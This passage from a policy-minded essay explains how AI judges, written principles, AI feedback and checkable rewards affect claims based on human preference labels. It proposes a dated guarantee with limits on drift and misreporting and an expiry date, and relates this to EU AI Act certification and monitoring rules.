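A hypothetical example shows how. A judge catches 90% of an old model's bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of its good ones. If 20% of the old model's answers are bad, the judge flags 26% of them all, and the correction gives the right figure:

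```
estimated share of bad answers = (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%
```

A new model is wrong as often as the old one, but its answers are more persuasive, so the judge catches only 70% of the bad ones. The judge now flags 22% of answers, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of 15%. The new model appears to have improved by 5 points, although its error rate has not changed. New human labels for the new model's answers would reveal the mistake.

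### Principles, AI judges and checkable rewards

Developers increasingly train models with methods that need fewer human comparisons. How much this reduces the problem's importance depends on where human judgment enters each method.

With **checkable rewards**, software checks whether an answer is right. Changing social norms won't alter whether a mathematical proof passes a proof checker. Nobody has a comparable checker for tact, respect or fairness. Even where checkers exist, people still choose the problems and write the tests, and a program can pass every test without doing what its users need. But a claim that a model's proofs are correct doesn't rest on preference labels, so the argument above doesn't apply to it.

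Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human labels about harmfulness with a list of written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. This moves the judgment to an earlier stage, when people choose the principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* observes that the list is itself a collective choice, because someone has to decide whose principles to include and which should take priority when they conflict.

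Principles are easier to inspect than a million labels, and a developer can date them and revise them openly, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. But a model learns how to apply a word such as "offensive" from people's text and labels, so its standard can become outdated while the principle stays the same.

**AI feedback** can replace human labels even when a developer still claims that its model reflects what people prefer. Li and colleagues train AI judges to predict what share of a target population would prefer each of two replies. They trained and tested the judges on about 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had told to adopt randomly chosen personas, so the population in these tests was simulated. On a separate dataset with human labels, one of the judges agreed with the annotators 73% of the time. Before using such a judge to claim that its model reflects a real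 public, a developer would need to check the judge against that public.

Where human labels remain, each one can matter more. Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a developer that has a million pairs of outputs to evaluate. If 500 human labels set the threshold for a million verdicts, there is one label for every 2,000 verdicts, and 25 misreports make up 5% of the human data. Collecting 500 labels carefully and renewing them every year is much cheaper than doing the same for a million, but it also gives a small group of annotators more power over the result.

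With these methods, therefore, fewer claims depend on preference labels. The claims that still depend on them are often the ones that matter for a chatbot's legitimacy, such as the claim that it is respectful or that the public accepts its behaviour.

### A guarantee with an expiry date

A defensible guarantee would state when and how the developer collected the labels, and what would have to remain true for the claim to hold. For the chatbot that answers questions about medicines, it might look like this:

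| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 |
| Population | 1,000 US adults, chosen at random, with one label each |
| Question | "Is this an acceptable answer?" |
| Incentives | A fixed fee, with no bonus for agreeing and no stake in the result |
| Result | 5% said no, which gives a limit of 8.9% with 95% confidence |
| Assumed misreporting | At most 1 percentage point |
| Assumed drift | At most 2 percentage points a year |
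| Claim | Fewer than 12% of such judgments would be negative |
| Expiry | End of November 2027 |
| Reasons to ask again sooner | A new model version, a major change in medical advice, or a clear shift in the answers to anchor items |

The expiry date follows from the other entries:

```
lifetime = (claimed limit − statistical limit − misreporting) / drift per year
         = (12 − 8.9 − 1) / 2
         = about 1 year
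```

With 10,000 labels, the lifetime would be about 2.4 years. Collecting more labels could never extend it past three years unless the developer had reason to assume less drift. The limits on drift and misreporting are the weakest entries in the table, so the developer should explain where they come from. It could base the drift limit on surveys or repeated items, and the misreporting limit on how it recruited and paid annotators. If the regulator thinks norms could move by 4 points a year, it can halve the lifetime.

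Several parts of this already exist separately. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposes that dataset creators record when they collected the data, who took part and what those people earned. Collective Constitutional AI and Community Alignment describe the publics they drew on. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about the data, but not a numerical limit on drift. Son and colleagues' variation budget and the distances that Barber and colleagues use are such limits, but they appear in theorems, not in developers' public claims.

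The AI Act, as passed in 2024, also makes certificates from outside assessors expire after at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, although providers can assess most Annex III systems themselves. For systems in the grace period, a significant change in design triggers full compliance. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release, and the European Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask providers to repeat a sample of their human judgments at fixed intervals, which would give a change in public standards some of the legal weight that a change in design already has.

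*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* still lists certified guarantees under realistic changes in the data as unsolved. It also raises the questions of who should choose the rules and the threats that a system must withstand, and how other people could contest those choices. The same questions apply to the figure of 2 points a year in the table, since a developer has an interest in assuming that opinions change slowly. No major developer appears to have published a guarantee about preference labels that states its limits on drift and misreporting and its expiry date.
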